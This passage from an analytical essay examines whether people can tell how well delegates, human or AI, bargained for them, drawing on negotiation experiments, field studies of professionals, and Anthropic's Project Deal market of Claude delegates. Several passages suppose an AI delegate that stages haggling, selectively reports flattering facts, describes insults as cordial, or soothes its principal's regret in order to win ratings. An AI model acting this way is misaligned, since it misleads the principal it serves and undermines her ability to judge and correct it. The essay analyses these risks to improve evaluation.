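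The quick "yes" is evidence about the buyer's limit. The seller may regret the first sale more than $5 warrants, but she has correctly learned that her opening price was probably too low. Anyone judging whether a delegate bargained well would want to know the same thing.

A principal knows how quickly the buyer agreed only if somebody tells her. Otherwise, she can't distinguish a delegate that sells at its first asking price from one that gets the same price after an hour of haggling. If the delegate tells her that the buyer agreed immediately, she may approve of it less, so a delegate that wants high ratings has a reason to haggle for show. With a buyer who would have agreed to $85 at once, it could open at $95, let him talk it down to $80, and describe a hard-fought sale. She might well prefer that story, even though she would receive $5 less than if the delegate had asked for $85.

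### What the other party and other people got

Novemsky and Schweitzer distinguish two kinds of comparison. In an internal comparison, a buyer compares her gain with the seller's. In an external one, she compares her price with what other buyers paid.

Their first experiment had 354 students negotiate over a used truck. Each buyer could get another truck for $5,500 and each seller had another buyer at $3,500, which left a $2,000 bargaining range. Afterwards the experimenter pretended to have started the discussion too early and asked one pair to reveal its price. In some sessions this pair had agreed on $5,500 (or, in one session, $5,250), and in others on $4,500. The students then rated their satisfaction with the outcome and with the process on 11-point scales, and the researchers added the two ratings. Buyers averaged 12.9 after hearing the high price and 11.8 after hearing the low one.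 Sellers averaged 11.8 and 12.9, respectively.

Hearing one stranger's price changed the students' satisfaction by about a point, even though they had just spent up to 40 minutes bargaining and knew how it had gone. The evidence is weaker than the researchers' word "dramatic" implies. Both differences are significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-sided test, and everyone in a session heard the same price, so the students' answers weren't fully independent.

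The second experiment used the same truck but did not reveal anyone's price. Before negotiating, 188 students predicted the price they would agree on. Afterwards, they estimated the other party's limit and guessed how their result compared with those of others in the same role. The researchers then tested how much of the variation in satisfaction each kind of information explained among the 156 students who reached a deal and answered every question.

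| Information used to predict satisfaction | Variation explained, buyers | Variation explained, sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Price and the other party's estimated gain | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| Price and how far it beat the prediction | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Guess about how others in the same role did | 22.8% | 16.5% |
| All of the above | 21.1% | 18.5% |

(The figures include a penalty for using more information, which is why "all of the above" can score below a single item.)

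Everyone in a given role had the same outside offer, so the price determines each side's surplus share. At the average price of $4,850, a seller's share was about 0.68. The first row therefore shows that surplus share had little to do with satisfaction, explaining less than 1% of its variation among buyers. The students' guesses about how others had done explained far more, although they had no information about others' deals. Satisfaction may partly have caused these guesses, since a student who is pleased with a deal for any reason is likely to guess that she beat the others. The first experiment is better evidence of causation because the experimenter controlled which price the students heard.

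Judging a deal by comparing it with other deals is reasonable, since this is also the best way to separate a delegate's work from its luck. But the students compared themselves with an imagined crowd or with a single pair. A principal who knew a fair sample of prices for bicycles like hers could judge her deal much better by the same kind of comparison.

The third and fourth experiments varied what people knew about the other party. In the third, Novemsky and Schweitzer asked 265 people at a train station to imagine buying an old coin for $80 when they would have paid up to $110. Some also read what a friend had paid for a similar coin, or the lowest price the seller would have accepted. In the fourth, 155 students read versions of the same story in which the seller's lowest acceptable price differed. The table gives the students' average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 9, when they had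 no information about the friend's price.

| Participants | Seller's lowest price | Buyer's surplus share | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train station | Not given | Unknown | 5.68 |
| Train station | $70 | 0.75 | 4.73 |
| Train station | $30 | 0.38 | 3.10 |
| Students | $80 | 1.00 | 6.04 |
| Students | $70 | 0.75 | 5.36 |
| Students | $50 | 0.50 | 2.77 |

Every buyer in the table pays $80 and gains $30. Within each group, buyers who learned the seller's limit were more satisfied when their share of the surplus was larger. Ordinary people can evidently judge a deal by surplus share when they know the other side's limit. Missing information, rather than indifference or confusion, may therefore explain much of the weak relation between satisfaction and results in the truck exercise.

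Those who didn't know the seller's limit averaged 5.68, compared with 4.73 for those who learned they had captured three quarters of the surplus. The difference is not significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.083), but it fits research by Larrick and Wu, which Novemsky and Schweitzer cite. In that research, negotiators tended to assume they had claimed most of the surplus. If people assume they did very well unless told otherwise, an accurate figure will often disappoint them, even when they did well.

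Novemsky and Schweitzer considered another explanation, that buyers who learned the limit felt bad about getting more than the seller. The fourth experiment counts against this, because the students were happiest when the seller gained nothing and least happy when both sides gained equally. They seem to have minded the money they had failed to get. But the students were imagining a purchase from a stranger, and people may feel differently about a neighbour.

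The friend's price could raise or lower satisfaction. At the train station, people who didn't know the seller's limit had an average satisfaction of 7.31 if the friend had paid $100 and 4.41 if he had paid $60. Learning that the friend had overpaid made them happier with the same purchase, whereas learning the seller's limit made them less happy even when they had done well. A delegate that knew both facts and wanted a good rating would have an obvious reason to mention the friend's overpayment rather than the seller's limit.

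### Deals with many open issues

Negotiators can also regret alternatives that nobody has mentioned. Novemsky and Schweitzer describe research by Naquin (2003) in which people were less satisfied after negotiating over many issues than over few, because they worried that they had missed chances to do better. Novemsky and Schweitzer call this worry legitimate, since people do miss such chances.

The number of possible deals grows quickly with the number of issues. If the bicycle's price has five possible levels, there are five possible deals. If the parties must also settle the delivery, date, accessories and payment method, each with five options, there are 3,125. The seller can then imagine many more ways she might have done better, and she has little chance of checking them all.

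Extra issues may also make the deal better. If the buyer badly wants the lights and the lock, and they are worth little to the seller, the seller can include them for a higher price and both gain. A delegate that looks for such trades and explains them might get its principal a better deal, but leave the principal with more doubts about it, than a delegate that settles the price and mentions nothing else. It is uncertain whether this happens with delegates, because Naquin's explanation depends on thoughts people have about their own bargaining, and a principal who sees only the final package may never think of the other 3,124 possible packages.

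Curhan and Brown (2012), in their review *Parallel and Divergent Predictors of Objective and Subjective Value in Negotiation*, find that some factors raise or lower objective results and subjective value together, while others improve one at the expense of the other. Focusing on the target clearly does the latter, and pushing harder may as well. Lipp, Smolinski and Kesting found that a more aggressive counteroffer lowered subjective value for both negotiators, including the one who made it. An evaluator therefore can't assume a fixed relation between the two measures, because it depends on how the delegates' behavior differs.

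### The case for taking satisfaction seriously

Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu give reasons not to ignore satisfaction, even though it is a poor guide to results. People value a good relationship or a fair process for its own sake, and will pay for it. In ultimatum games, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing, players often give up money for fairness. Subjective value also influences what people do next, since they act on what they believe about a deal, whether or not the belief is accurate.

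The MIT students provided some evidence of this. Near the end of their course, weeks after the recycling exercise, they rated their earlier counterparts as possible teammates for a negotiation that would count towards their grades. Students who had reported higher subjective value rated their counterpart higher (a standardised coefficient of 0.42, where 0 means no relation). The points they had scored against that person were almost unrelated to the rating (0.05). The grades depended only on results, so the students had a reason to choose useful teammates over pleasant ones, though a counterpart who is easy to work with may be both.

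In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) ran a two-round negotiation study and found that people with higher subjective value after the first round got better economic results in the second, individually and jointly with the other party. This held when the researchers controlled for first-round economic results. Subjective value also predicted people's wish to negotiate with the same counterpart again, while first-round economic results did not.

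The finding is important because it makes satisfaction a predictor of later earnings, as well as something a negotiator might accept in place of money. A seller who accepts $5 less from a regular customer and keeps the conversation friendly may earn more over ten sales. The finding doesn't establish that good feelings caused the better results. Controlling for the first-round deal removes one rival explanation, but two people who communicate well might enjoy the first round and do well in the second for that reason alone. *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange* (Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues, 2015) offers some support for a causal effect. It found that earlier profitable or unprofitable exchanges changed people's emotions, motives and opening positions in a later negotiation.

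Good feelings about one negotiation can also do harm in the next when the counterpart is new. Becker and Curhan (2018), in *The Dark Side of Subjective Value in Sequential Negotiations*, examined this partly through real negotiations between employees of an American transportation company and fuel suppliers. According to MIT Sloan, a good outcome made the employees proud, and that pride hurt them in their next negotiation with a different supplier. Employees who had done less well often recovered in the next deal. Chance alone could produce part of that pattern, because an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, but MIT Sloan reports that the researchers later confirmed the finding. The benefit of subjective value therefore seems to depend on a continuing relationship.

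Elfenbein and Curhan, in *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences*, argue that negotiators do care how they and their counterparts feel, and that they *should*. One could extend this argument to delegates, whose duty of loyalty covers more than price. If the principal wants to stay on good terms with the buyer because he is her neighbour, a delegate that gets another $10 by insulting him has failed her. An evaluator who looks only at surplus share would count this as a success. On this view, satisfaction is part of what the delegate owes the principal, and a low rating is evidence of a loss rather than a distorted measurement of the price.

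The argument works best for the things that satisfaction is about, such as a good relationship or fair treatment. The principal wants a friendly neighbour. If her delegate insulted him and then reported a cordial conversation, she would only believe that he was friendly, and she would rate the relationship highly until she next met him. A delegate owes her the good relationship or fair treatment she asked for, not just a pleasant feeling about it.

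It is less clear whether she is owed the feeling of regret itself. Regret is unpleasant and may serve no purpose once the bicycle is sold. A delegate could spare her some of it, without harming her, by truthfully reminding her that $65 is $25 more than her minimum. This seems a legitimate part of good service if she has also learned whatever she needs to know for later decisions. But she may be about to decide whether to use the same delegate again. Regret about a badly handled sale would then be useful to her, and soothing it would help the delegate and harm her.

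People who negotiate for themselves can accept a lower price in exchange for a friendlier conversation because the money is theirs. A delegate needs some sign that the principal would make the same trade. Otherwise it could excuse any weak result by claiming that it gave up money for goodwill.

### A principal who took no part in the bargaining

Only four of the 16 questions in the Subjective Value Inventory concern the terms of the agreement. The other 12 presuppose that the respondent was present at the negotiation, so they change or lose their meaning when a delegate negotiated instead.

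The questions about the self ask whether the negotiator lost face, felt competent, acted on her principles and behaved appropriately. A principal whose delegate sold a bicycle for her is unlikely to feel more competent as a negotiator, though she might feel clever for choosing that delegate or setting a good target. The questions about principles still matter, because the delegate acted in her name and she may be ashamed to learn that it lied to the buyer. But she can answer them only as far as she knows what it did.

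On process, the inventory asks whether the counterpart listened to the principal's concerns and how easy it was to reach an agreement. With a delegate there are two conversations, and the buyer may have listened to the delegate while the delegate ignored the principal. She may well answer about the delegate, since she spoke only to it. She would probably also say the agreement was very easy to reach, because she did none of the work. Being spared that work is a real benefit, but she gets it whether the delegate is careful or careless.

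The relationship questions ask about trust in the counterpart and the prospects for dealing with him again. These still matter as much when the counterpart is a landlord, an employer or a neighbour. They matter little when he is a stranger who bought a bicycle, and the principal's continuing relationship is with her delegate. The MIT students chose future teammates based on feelings rather than results. If principals choose delegates the same way, the most pleasant delegates will keep their clients regardless of the prices they get.

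The two-round finding also applies poorly to delegated negotiation. When people bargain for themselves, the person who feels good after the first round also bargains in the second, where she may share more information, try harder or make friendlier offers. A principal who delegates does none of this herself. Her good mood might affect the second round indirectly if she gives her delegate a fuller briefing or sets a different target, but the experiment offers no evidence on that. The counterpart does negotiate again, and a buyer whom the delegate treated well may be easier to deal with next time. The study is therefore a better argument for attending to the counterpart's subjective value, on which some tests already score AI agents, than for trusting the principal's.

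People who took no part in a negotiation can still form the impressions that the questionnaire measures, just from reading the conversation. In one study reported in *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical*, participants each read five chat negotiations, imagined that they were one of the parties, and answered a 13-item version of the questionnaire on subjective value. A principal, however, often has only her delegate's summary rather than the dialogue itself.

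Novemsky and Schweitzer's coin experiments may resemble a principal's position more closely. The participants, who were people at a train station, never bargained. They read a short account of a purchase, containing only what the researchers chose to mention, and then rated it. Psychologists usually regard imagined scenarios as weaker evidence than live negotiation, but a principal who reads a report is in much the same situation as these participants.

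Information about other people's prices also affected the readers much more than the students. In the truck exercise, hearing a high price rather than a low one changed satisfaction by about 0.3 standard deviations. In the train station scenario, having a friend who overpaid rather than one who got a bargain changed it by about 1.7. These effects are only loosely comparable, because the experiments differed in their participants and in the prices they mentioned, and a friend with an identical coin is a more direct comparison than another pair of students. But the students also had up to 40 minutes of offers, arguments and reactions to draw on when they rated their deals, while the readers had a few paragraphs.

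## Field studies of clients judging human professionals

Lawyers, estate agents and doctors have served clients for centuries, so they offer the longest record of principals who depend on someone they can't easily check. Some researchers have recorded only how well such professionals served people, while others have also asked the clients what they thought. Doctors and teachers don't negotiate deals, but their patients and students have the same difficulty as the bicycle seller in recognizing whether they were served well.

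### Why experience alone doesn't teach the buyer

Economists classify goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, credit the older part of this classification to Phillip Nelson. Buyers know what petrol is like in advance, have to inspect clothes before buying, and find out what a wine is like by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards.

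Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples, because the expert who decides what the customer needs also sells it to her. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work equally well whether the old pair was faulty or the mechanic replaced it too early. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so a toothache doesn't prove that the dentist neglected anything. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that even after the customer pays the bill, she still worries that she may have paid for work that nobody did or that she didn't need.

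Repeated experience doesn't solve this. If brakes work equally well after honest and dishonest repairs, then working brakes have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a driver who has had twenty such repairs has learned nothing from them about her mechanic's honesty. She will have learned which garage is quick and polite, and she may come to choose garages on that basis because she can observe it.

A negotiated sale is only partly a credence good. The bicycle seller knows she got $65, but she doesn't know what another delegate would have got. Selling a different bicycle to a different buyer later won't help her find out unless she can compare her prices with what other people got for similar bicycles.

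### Estate agents and their own homes

Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, used estate agents' sales of their own homes to estimate what a more motivated delegate would have achieved. They compared these sales with the ones agents made for clients, using data on nearly 100,000 sales around Chicago. After they controlled for the features they could observe, agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

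The way agents are paid could explain this. Suppose a house would sell for $300,000 and the agent keeps 1.5% of the price after splitting the commission with her firm and the buyer's agent. Holding out for another 3.7% would earn a client $11,100 before commission, but the agent would earn only about $167 for an extra week and a half of showings and phone calls. If she owned the house, she would keep nearly all of the $11,100. An agent therefore has good reason to persuade a client to accept an early offer.

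At these prices, a quicker sale would cost clients almost $1,200 for each day saved. Some may want to sell quickly, but few would knowingly accept that loss.

The comparison helps separate fidelity from capability. People in the same profession make both kinds of sale, so their skill should be roughly equal, but their stake in the price differs greatly. Levitt and Syverson also found that the gap grew with how much more the agent knew than the client, as one would expect if agents were exploiting that advantage.

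The main weakness is that agents may own better houses. A sales database records the number of bedrooms but may miss a new kitchen or a good view. *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (Liu, Nowak and Smith, 2018) tested this possibility using text describing homes in Phoenix and Atlanta. When the analysis left out the text, agents appeared to sell their own homes at a premium of 3 to 4%, similar to what Levitt and Syverson had found. The premium dissipated once the text was included. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), reaches the same conclusion and attributes the earlier estimates to omitted variables.

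This serious objection makes 3.7% look more like an upper estimate than a settled figure, but it doesn't show that agents everywhere serve clients as well as they serve themselves. An agent may also write a better description of her own house, and controlling for the text would then remove part of the effect that Levitt and Syverson wanted to measure.

Levitt and Syverson had sales records but no ratings from sellers, so their study isn't evidence that clients can't recognise poor service. Even if the gap is real, the clients may have been happy or unhappy with their agents.

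### Financial advisers and the people who tested them

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, collected both kinds of evidence. Trained testers posing as clients made nearly 300 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area and presented different investment portfolios. One portfolio chased recent returns, which suited the advisers' financial interests because it gave them a reason to recommend more trading. Others, such as a diversified portfolio of index funds with very low fees, ran against those interests.

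This design can distinguish a self-interested adviser from one who tells clients what they want to hear. The advisers encouraged the return-chasing and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. An adviser who only wanted to please would have supported whatever portfolio the client brought in.

After their visits, most testers said they would be willing to go back to the adviser with their own money. Their training for the task and their knowledge of the portfolio they presented might have been expected to make them harder to impress than ordinary clients. The meetings may have been pleasant and professional even if the advice was poor.

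These ratings show that a client can be satisfied with advice that economists consider bad. They are weaker evidence about whether clients can tell good advice from bad. Even if the ratings were generous on average, they would still carry some information if testers were more willing to return to the advisers who gave sound advice. The testers had none of their own money at stake, and Mullainathan and colleagues judged the advice against standard financial theory rather than following its results for years. An adviser who sincerely believed in expensive funds would score badly by that standard without being disloyal.

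Clients can easily miss the cost of bad advice, even after years. Suppose a client invests $100,000 in a market that returns 5% a year. After 20 years she would have about $265,000. If extra fees took one percentage point each year, she would have about $219,000, which is about $46,000 less. Her statement would still show that her money had more than doubled, so she may well recommend her adviser to a friend.

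### Satisfied patients and their health

The best-known study of patients is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), in which Fenton, Jerant and colleagues studied 51,946 adults who took part in a national American survey between 2000 and 2007. They measured each person's satisfaction with care in one year and use of health care in the next, and they followed a subsample for deaths until the end of 2006. The table compares the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, after adjustment for other differences between them.

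| Outcome | Difference for the most satisfied patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% |
| Total spending | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% |
| Rate of death | 26% higher | 5% to 53% |

The most satisfied patients also used emergency departments less. One explanation for the other findings is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests, drugs and procedures, some of which do harm.

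There are good reasons to doubt that explanation, at least for deaths. The MetaFilter post *I can or can not get no satisfaction* quotes a response by the physician Brenda Sirovich, who was concerned that the 26% excess in deaths was far larger than the differences in more immediate outcomes. If satisfaction led to deaths through extra treatment, we would expect a larger difference in treatment than in deaths, because most extra treatment doesn't kill anyone. The confidence interval is wide enough that the true excess could be much smaller. In *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the journal, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) asked whether the result was spurious and suggested methodological reasons why patients with better experiences might also have higher death rates. For example, a seriously ill patient may see her doctors more often, get more of their attention and be grateful for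 it. Adjusting for recorded illness corrects for this only to the extent that the survey measured how ill she was.

Other studies have found the opposite relation. *Patient Satisfaction and Its Relationship With Clinical Quality and Inpatient Mortality in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Glickman and colleagues, 2010) found that heart-attack patients at 25 American hospitals had lower death rates where patients were more satisfied. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) found mostly positive associations across 55 studies.

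These results contradict Fenton and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Fenton and colleagues compared satisfied people with dissatisfied people, whoever their doctors were, while Glickman and colleagues compared hospitals. Only the hospital comparison comes close to testing whether patients can recognise a better provider. Even there, the hospitals may have treated different kinds of patients, and patients who died could not fill in the surveys.

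### Student ratings and later courses

The cleanest evidence comes from the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its required introductory courses, so popular professors can't attract the best students. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used this to compare professors by their students' ratings, by results in the course they taught, and by the same students' results in later required courses that built on it. *Two Professors Try to Redefine Professor Quality* (2010) reports that the study covered 10,534 students from 2000 to 2007.

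In an earlier version of the paper, Carrell and West report that students' ratings of professors predicted achievement in the same course but were poor predictors of achievement in later ones. When a professor's students did well in the first mathematics course, they did significantly worse in related courses afterwards. *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, a blog post on the published version, describes the correlation between professors' effects on achievement in the first course and in later ones as small and negative. Students of more experienced professors tended to do worse in the first course and better in later ones.

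A likely reason is that some professors prepare students narrowly for the exam, while others make the course harder and teach the underlying mathematics better. Students who struggled in the first course may also have learned to work harder. In either case, a student who rates her professor at the end of term doesn't yet know how she will do in the next course, and she never finds out how she would have done with another professor.

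This is a problem for outcome scores as well as for satisfaction. The exam in the first course was an objective outcome by ordinary standards, but an academy that promoted professors based on its results would have favoured those whose students later fell behind. A delegate's price can mislead in the same way. If the delegate gets $85 for the bicycle by hiding a cracked frame, the price looks excellent but doesn't reflect the trouble when the buyer comes back.

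The academy has military students and a highly standardised curriculum, so the finding may not carry over to other universities. Researchers have more often used *multisection studies*, in which several teachers take separate classes of the same course and all the students sit a common exam. They then check whether the classes that rated their teachers more highly got higher marks. In a 1981 meta-analysis of such studies, Peter Cohen found a correlation of about 0.43, which would make ratings quite a useful measure of teaching.

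Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) re-examined this literature in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* and concluded that ratings and learning aren't related. According to Campus Morning Mail's *It's the learning not the liking that matters*, they attribute the earlier result to small studies and publication bias, and found little or no correlation in the large studies. In a study of ten classes, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual level, compared with 0.20 in a study of 100. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will therefore tend to report large correlations even when the true one is close to zero.

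Uttl and colleagues disagree with Carrell and West about whether students' ratings of teachers track learning in the same course. Carrell and West's study has the advantage of random assignment, while Uttl and colleagues' meta-analysis covers many more institutions. Neither supports the idea that students' ratings show which teachers have given them lasting knowledge.

### Where ratings did follow quality

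The positive findings suggest that clients are good judges of what they can see. Hospital patients can see whether nurses come when called and whether anyone explains their medicines, and both may affect how well they recover. But visible results help clients judge a professional only when they go together with the results that matter. Students at the Air Force Academy knew roughly how they were doing in the current course, and their ratings reflected it, but those results didn't go together with the ones that mattered.

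A known benchmark should help for the same reason. A homeowner whose neighbour has just sold an identical house has a good idea of what hers should fetch, so her agent has less room to mislead her. Levitt and Syverson's finding that the gap grew with the agent's informational advantage is consistent with this, although it concerns the service clients got rather than how they rated it. In Novemsky and Schweitzer's experiments, participants who imagined buying a coin also judged their deal by their share of the surplus once they knew the seller's limit.

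Repeated dealings protect a client less than they might seem to, because she can punish bad service only if she detects it. In the laboratory markets that Dulleck and Kerschbamer ran with a colleague, letting sellers build a reputation had little effect on how honestly they served buyers, while making them liable for service that failed to solve the buyer's problem had a large effect. For a delegate, repetition probably helps most when the deals are similar and somebody records the prices. A company that buys the same fuel every month can spot a bad deal much more easily than a family that sells one house in twenty years.

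### What is different about an AI delegate

Because an estate agent can't sell the same house twice, Levitt and Syverson had to compare different houses, and their data may have missed some of the differences. A researcher can give an AI delegate the same bicycle, briefing and simulated buyer repeatedly or in parallel. She can also change only the delegate's incentives, for example by telling one copy that its operator earns a fee on quick sales. Any consistent difference in price must then come from that instruction, because everything else is the same. She would need many runs, since the same model can bargain differently each time. Outside a simulation, she also can't repeat the negotiation exactly with the same human buyer, who will remember the first offer.

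The other difference is that an operator can keep every message an AI delegate sends, to its principal and to the other side, so an evaluator can check whether the delegate ignored a better offer or described the sale inaccurately. Mullainathan and colleagues depended on what their testers remembered and wrote down after each meeting. Audits with invented clients also become much cheaper when the tester doesn't have to sit through the meeting.

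An ordinary user gets these advantages only if somebody tells her the findings. She still sells one bicycle and reads one report, and she may be worse off than the homeowner in one respect. If most of her neighbours use the same AI model to sell their bicycles, its weaknesses will lower their prices as well as hers, so comparing her price with theirs won't reveal the problem.

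## Experiments in which people were represented by AI delegates

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a small market in which AI delegates traded its employees' belongings. It ran the market four times in parallel with the same people, goods and instructions, but the model representing some participants differed between runs. The company then asked participants what they thought of the results. It concluded that people with the weaker model got worse deals but "didn't seem to notice it". The evidence for worse deals is good, but the evidence that people didn't notice is much weaker, because the survey was too small to detect even a fairly good ability to judge the deals.

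### Four copies of one market

Sixty-nine Anthropic employees in San Francisco volunteered for the experiment, which the company called Project Deal. Each had a budget of $100 and afterwards received a gift card for that amount, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their delegate to behave. Their answers became the delegate's instructions. The delegates then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting their principals again.

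In two of the markets, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know about this difference, and they didn't learn which market was real until they had completed the survey. The real market was one of the two that used only Opus. Its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants later met to exchange the goods.

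This design avoids several problems of the field studies. The researchers assigned models at random in the mixed markets, so the people with Haiku didn't have less appealing belongings or lower standards on average. Every market offered the same goods, so the researchers could compare the price of the same item under both models. They showed participants the actual results, so a delegate's flattering account of its own work can't explain the ratings.

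### What the stronger model was worth

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Selling price, 44 items that each model sold once | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Selling price, all four markets | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Buying price, all four markets | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

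The $3.64 comes from items that an Opus delegate sold in one mixed market and a Haiku delegate sold in the other. The two figures below it come from a model of all 782 sales, which compares sales of the same item and adjusts for both the buyer's and the seller's delegate. In one example from Anthropic, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several buyers bid the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for it and settled for $35. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

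Anthropic compares these advantages with a median price of $12 and a mean of $20.05. The mean is the better baseline for an average difference, and relative to it the advantage is about 13% for sellers and 12% for buyers. The average participant in the real market took part in five to six deals. At these differences, a participant would be about $13 better off with Opus over five deals, not counting any gain from the extra deals.

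The researchers warn that the price differences could overstate the effect of the model, because which sales took place wasn't random. An Opus delegate might have found keener buyers as well as bargained better. The distinction matters when comparing how well the models bargain, but it hardly matters to the principal, since finding a keen buyer is part of the delegate's job.

Average prices by pairing are harder to interpret, because Haiku buyers probably bought more expensive items as well as paying more for the same ones. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap of $5.55 is more than twice the $2.45 difference between buyer models in the same-item comparison. The blogger dgallitelli reads the $24.18 as a sign that stronger delegates were exploiting weaker ones, and adds, drawing on the experiment's technical appendix, that Haiku sellers averaged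 $18.84 from Opus buyers and $19.69 from Haiku buyers.

Prices and the number of deals don't fully measure the outcome a principal cares about. In the real market, one delegate bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. This purchase counts as a completed deal, and a low price would make it look like a good one. A person whose delegate makes two extra deals may therefore be no better off. A fuller score would add up each person's gains relative to the limits she gave in her interview, and subtract something for unneeded purchases such as the second snowboard.

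### Whether satisfaction differed

The press stated the satisfaction finding more strongly than the company did. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* adds that the losers "don't even notice", and dgallitelli writes that the disadvantaged party "cannot tell". Sixty-one of the 69 participants started the survey and 52 finished it. They rated their satisfaction with individual deals from 1 to 7, and Opus deals scored 0.217 points higher (*p* = 0.378).

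That *p*-value means a difference this large would turn up by chance fairly often even if the model had no effect. It doesn't mean that the effect is zero, and it allows a rough calculation of how large the effect could be. A *p*-value of 0.378 corresponds to an estimate about 0.88 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.217 / 0.88, or about 0.25. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

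0.217 ± 1.96 × 0.246, or about −0.27 to 0.70.

The data are compatible with people liking Haiku's deals slightly better, or liking Opus's deals better by 0.70 points on a seven-point scale. If the difference were that large, it would be hard to say that people didn't notice it.

We can estimate how large a difference in satisfaction to expect from the MIT students who negotiated for themselves, whose feelings about the terms had a correlation of only 0.25 with their results. Suppose Opus improved a person's results by a full standard deviation, which is generous. If participants in Project Deal judged as well as the students, their satisfaction would rise by a quarter of a standard deviation. That is 0.30 points if ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points across deals, which is an assumption but ordinary for such scales. The observed difference of 0.217 isn't far below that.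 With a standard error of 0.25, even a true difference of 0.30 would be statistically significant less than a quarter of the time.

So the participants may have judged their deals about as well as people who sat through the whole negotiation, which is still poorly. The survey can't distinguish poor judgement from no judgement at all.

Participants also rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06, a closer match than the satisfaction ratings. This is not necessarily stronger evidence that people saw no difference, because a deal can be fair and still be worse for one side than it could have been. For example, if most people would pay about $12 for a lamp, few would call a price of either $11 or $13.50 unfair.

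The averages could also hide a difference that participants noticed. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a skilled Opus buyer and a skilled Opus seller would move the rating in opposite directions. Averaging all the Opus deals would then cancel most of the effect, and both models would score close to 4 no matter how perceptive the participants were.

### Ranking the markets

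Anthropic also asked participants to rank their four bundles of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle.

If people had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur about a third of the time (sign test, *p* = 0.345), so the result doesn't rule out random choice. But the test could easily have missed a real preference, because a split among 28 people has to be at least 20 to 8 to be significant at the 5% level. If 70% of all such people preferred their Opus bundle, a sample of this size would reach that threshold only 53% of the time, and if 60% did, only 15% of the time. The true share could plausibly be anything from about 40% to nearly 80%.

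Taken at face value, the 17-to-11 split is somewhat informative. An evaluator who started from even odds about which bundle came from Opus could use a participant's preference to identify it correctly 61% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 17/11, or about 1.55, which is higher than the 1.14 estimated earlier for satisfaction ratings. But 39% of people would choose the weaker delegate for their next sale, even after seeing what both had done.

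People could also rank the Haiku bundle higher without making a mistake, because the bundles contained different goods. One delegate might have found the books its principal had wanted for months, while the other got better prices on things she cared less about. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Opus bundle is worth $15 more to its owner on average, and that this difference varies between people with a standard deviation of $50. If the differences follow a bell curve, 62% of people would be better off with their Opus bundle. Of 28 participants with perfect judgement, about 17 would then be expected to prefer the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku bundle, which matches the actual split.

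Recognising a worse deal is therefore different from recognising a worse delegate. A participant might value every item correctly and still be unable to tell which model had served her, because luck with the goods outweighed the difference in skill. This is as much of a problem for choosing a delegate as poor judgement is. It also means that the claim that people "didn't notice" a bad deal rests partly on the wrong comparison. Testing that claim would require comparing the rankings with what each bundle was worth to its owner, rather than with the name of the model.

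### Seeing all four results

The participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered the survey. The owner of the folding bicycle, for example, could see that it sold for $65 in one market and $38 in another. Outside the experiment, a principal whose delegate sold it for $38 would see only that price and have no particular reason to object to it. The difference in satisfaction between the models would therefore probably be smaller than the 0.217 points Anthropic found.

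The extra information might have helped less than it seems. A participant had around 20 transactions to look over, about five in each of the four markets. Most were for small sums, and three of the markets would never affect her. She might have paid more attention to a single sale of something valuable. Two of the markets also ran in public on Slack, so she could have read some of the haggling.

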